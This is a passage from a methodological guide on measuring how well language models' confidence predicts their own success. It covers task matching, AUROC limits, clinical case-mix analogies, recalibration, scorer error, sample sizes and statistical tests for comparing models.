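The simplest way to give every model the same accuracy is to draw equal numbers of right and wrong answers from its results, but this distorts measured calibration. A model that assigns 0.8 confidence to every answer and gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right has an ECE of zero. If a researcher keeps all 200 wrong answers and a random 200 of the right ones, its ECE rises to 0.3, although the model has not changed. AUROC stays the same on average because the researcher removes right answers at random. Researchers should therefore measure calibration on the full set of tasks and use a different kind of matching for discrimination.

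#### How the mix of tasks limits AUROC

Even a model that knew its exact chance of success on every task could not predict which attempts would be lucky. Its highest possible AUROC for in-advance confidence depends on how much those chances vary. Take two tasks with success rates p and q, where p is higher. The model succeeds only on the first with probability p(1 − q) and only on the second with probability q(1 − p), and the difference between these is p − q. Averaging over all pairs of tasks gives

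highest AUROC = ½ + (average of |p − q|) / (4a(1 − a))

where a is accuracy. The table applies this to two invented models that attempt the same 1,000 tasks.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it solves 90% of the time | 400 | 700 |
| Tasks it solves 70% of the time | 0 | 300 |
| Tasks it solves 50% of the time | 200 | 0 |
| Tasks it solves 10% of the time | 400 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 84% |
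| Highest AUROC in advance | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Even if both models knew their own chances of success perfectly, AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.66 because the tasks are more uniformly easy for the larger model. These values are the limits for each model, so if AUROC were flat between the two, the larger model would be much closer to its limit. The limit does not apply to after-the-fact confidence.

Each model should therefore get its own set of tasks, chosen so that both models have the same distribution of success rates across tasks, not just the same average. The best possible self-assessment score is then the same for both models.

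#### Two pitfalls

The larger model now faces harder tasks, and it may fail them for different reasons than the smaller model fails its own. A small model might fail on long problems, which are easy to recognise in advance, and a larger one on problems with a hidden trap. Barkan and colleagues avoided this in their coding contracts by using only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed. But this kept only 464 of 1,140 tasks and removed every task that some models solved and others failed. A study could report results from both designs, since they have different weaknesses.

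The other pitfall is selecting tasks based on a single attempt. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, one attempt at each will produce about 50 failures. Those 50 tasks are no harder than the rest, and the model would solve about 95% of them on a second attempt. The smaller model in the table would, on a second attempt, solve 76% of the tasks it solved the first time and 24% of those it failed. Researchers should select tasks based on repeated attempts and score the model on a separate attempt. Even with ten attempts, the estimated success rate for a task that the model solves half the time has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

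The same noise inflates estimates of the highest possible AUROC, because estimated rates vary more than true ones. If a model's true rate is 50% on every task, the correct limit is 0.50, but the formula gives about 0.68 when the rates are estimated from ten attempts. Using nine attempts to rank the tasks and the tenth to score that ranking avoids this inflation, though the result tends to be slightly too low.

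### How medical researchers handle a change of patients

Doctors use prediction models to estimate risks, such as a patient's risk of dying within six months. When a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere, its AUROC may change because the model is wrong for the new patients or because those patients are more or less varied than the original ones. Researchers call the make-up of the patient group its case mix. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* includes how common the outcome is in case mix, and this corresponds to a language model's accuracy.

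Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, separate the effects of faulty predictions and a different case mix on a model's AUROC in new patients. They first calculate the AUROC to expect if every predicted risk were correct. To do this, they draw a random outcome for each new patient using the predicted risk as the probability, repeat this at least 100 times and calculate the AUROC of the simulated results. A difference between this benchmark and the AUROC from the actual outcomes suggests faulty predictions, while a difference between the benchmark and the original AUROC suggests a different case mix.

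In one of their simulations, the patients became more alike and the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The benchmark was also 0.88 to 0.89, so the predictions were as good as before. In another, the patients became more varied but the predictor had a weaker effect. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, although it should have risen to 0.96. A test of the change in AUROC alone flagged this case in at most 3% of samples.

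Real data show the same contrast. Nieboer and colleagues developed a model of six-month mortality after brain injury using data from one trial, then applied it to 14 other studies. In two of those studies, the model's AUROC was almost the same, 0.68 and 0.69, but the benchmarks were 0.69 and 0.77. The model therefore did about as well as it could have with the patients in the first study and clearly underperformed in the second.

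Case mix can change AUROC substantially. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models of cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the new-data median to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more similar to one another. Case mix can also make a model look better. In an example from *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023), AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.779 in a second trial, largely because its patients were more varied.

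Calibration can worsen while discrimination stays about the same. Van Calster and colleagues report that the AUROC of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, but average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%.

Researchers need to adapt the method for language models by using a separate benchmark for each one, such as the limit calculated from its success rates in step 3. A new language model changes both the confidence and the outcomes being predicted, whereas a hospital's choice of prediction model doesn't affect which of its patients were already likely to die.

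### Step 4: Recalibrate on held-out tasks

Recalibration removes differences that a user with past results could correct. An efficient method, used in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, is to split the test set randomly into halves, fit the correction on each half, measure the result on the other, and average over five such splits. Each model needs its own correction, and results should be reported both with and without it, since users see the uncorrected numbers. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) follows this practice, partly because temperature scaling can change the order of a classifier's confidence values.

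Once reliability is close to zero, the gap between a model's Brier score and a(1 − a) mostly reflects discrimination, but the corrected scores may still not be comparable between models. *Pitfalls* also measured log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to the correct label. Its correlation with accuracy rose from above 0.86 to above 0.95 after temperature scaling removed the calibration differences.

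The correction may be poor when failures are rare. A model with 95% accuracy makes about ten errors on 200 held-out tasks, which is very few to fit a curve to. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) found that temperature scaling sometimes made ECE worse for image classifiers.

### Step 5: Compare with simple predictors

A model's confidence is of little use if something much simpler predicts its success equally well. The easiest baseline to beat is predicting the model's overall success rate for every task, as in the Brier skill score. A stronger baseline uses task difficulty, such as the share of other models that solve a task. The most demanding is another model's estimate of the same outcomes. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes similar comparisons on trivia and mathematics, testing a predictor that reads the model's own internal states against random guessing,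 a predictor that uses only a numerical representation of the question, and the best predictor built from another model.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures from patients matched on factors such as age and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52. Most of the network's apparent skill had come from these factors. A language model's confidence could similarly depend on the topic or length of a question.

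*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on multiple-choice questions. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself, and Qwen was better at predicting both models. The result was similar when the predictor saw the question but not the answer.

This crossed design would also help in a study of size. If a small and a large model both predict the small model's results, accuracy and case mix are identical, so any difference comes from the predictions. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) criticises earlier work for testing different error detectors on different models. If the larger model predicts the small model's results better, it is better at judging tasks, but it may not be better at assessing itself.

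The outside model may also predict better simply because it is stronger. A fairer test of self-knowledge is whether adding the tested model's own confidence to the outside prediction improves that prediction on new tasks.

### Step 6: Check the scoring for each model

Cacioli found that an automatic scorer missed far more right answers from some models than from others. Even a scorer with the same error rate for every model can distort the comparison. For example, two models might each have a true AUROC of 0.80, with a scorer that wrongly rejects 2% of right answers regardless of confidence. On 1,000 tasks, a model with 50% accuracy has 500 real failures and 10 false ones, and its measured AUROC is 0.79. A model with 95% accuracy has 50 real failures and 19 false ones, so more than a quarter of its recorded failures are right answers. Its measured AUROC drops to 0.72, and the more accurate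 model appears to assess itself worse.

People should therefore check a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them or how confident it was. The sample should include many answers recorded as failures and cover both high and low confidence. Human verdicts are not perfect either. Van Calster and colleagues mention seven radiologists who looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and agreed unanimously on only 52. Having two people judge each answer would at least show how often the correct verdict is unclear.

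### How many tasks are enough

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil's paper of 1982 also gives a formula for the sampling error of AUROC. With A for AUROC, R for the number of right answers and W for the number of wrong ones, the standard error (SE) is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (RW)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ is the probability that two random right answers both have higher confidence than one random wrong answer, and Q₂ is the probability that one random right answer has higher confidence than two random wrong ones. These expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ are approximations that assume a particular shape for the confidence distributions.

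For an AUROC of 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the standard error is 0.0164, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.03.

| Accuracy on 1,000 tasks | Right | Wrong | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 | ±0.03 |
| 80% | 800 | 200 | ±0.04 |
| 90% | 900 | 100 | ±0.05 |
| 95% | 950 | 50 | ±0.06 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 | ±0.14 |

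The number of tasks with the rarer outcome, success or failure, limits the precision. A model with 95% accuracy needs about 3,900 tasks to match the precision that 1,000 tasks give at 50% accuracy, so strong models need either more tasks or harder ones. Medical guidelines have a similar rule of thumb. Debray and colleagues cite a minimum of 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, and warn that even larger samples can be imprecise. A model with 95% accuracy would need about 2,000 tasks to produce 100 failures.

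#### Testing the difference between two models

When two models attempt the same tasks, chance affects both. A batch with many deceptively easy-looking problems will probably lower both AUROCs. The standard error of the difference is therefore

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

where r is the correlation between the two estimates. Take AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.74, each from 1,000 tasks at 50% accuracy. If r is 0, the difference of 0.04 has an interval of ±0.044 and could be chance. If r is 0.5, the interval is ±0.031 and excludes zero. Comparing the two separate intervals would miss this.

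Barkan and colleagues compared one model's confidence at different steps of the same tasks, so the final outcomes were identical. They used a paired method that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988. For every success, it calculates the share of failures with lower confidence, and for every failure, the share of successes with higher confidence. It then uses how these shares vary together across two sets of confidence values to estimate the standard error of the difference in discrimination.

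Two models usually succeed on different tasks, so a paired bootstrap suits the comparison better than the standard DeLong test, which does not fit such data. The researcher draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps both models' confidence and verdicts for each task drawn, and recalculates the difference in AUROC. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences give the 95% confidence interval. Cacioli also used 2,000 resamples, but for each model separately, and repeated the whole calculation on each resample. Results for tasks from the same software project, or for several attempts at the same task, are not independent, so the researcher should draw them as a group.

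A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Servajean and Servajean call a difference in AUROC negligible only if its whole uncertainty interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. With 1,000 tasks, 50% accuracy and uncorrelated estimates, the observed difference would have to be within about 0.005 of zero to count as negligible. It therefore takes more data to show that self-assessment has stayed the same than to show that it has greatly improved.

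### Reading the results

The table compares a larger model with a smaller one. "Shared tasks" are the same for both models, and "matched tasks" are chosen so that both models have the same mix of success rates.

| Result on shared tasks | Result of the further checks | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises, mean confidence hardly changes, ECE and Brier score fall | Difference in AUROC on matched tasks is negligible | A gain in accuracy only |
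| Mean confidence moves closer to accuracy, and ECE falls by more than the gain in accuracy explains | AUROC is unchanged, and recalibrating both models removes the advantage | A gain in calibration |
| AUROC rises within task sets | AUROC also rises on matched tasks, and human scoring confirms it | A gain in discrimination |
| AUROC stays flat while accuracy rises | AUROC rises on matched tasks | A gain in discrimination that the easier mix of tasks had hidden |
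| AUROC rises | The highest possible AUROC rises too, and the result on matched tasks is uncertain | No conclusion about discrimination |
| AUROC stays flat | The interval for the difference extends beyond ±0.05 | No conclusion about discrimination |
| Any measure improves | The improvement disappears when people score the answers | No conclusion until the scoring is fixed |
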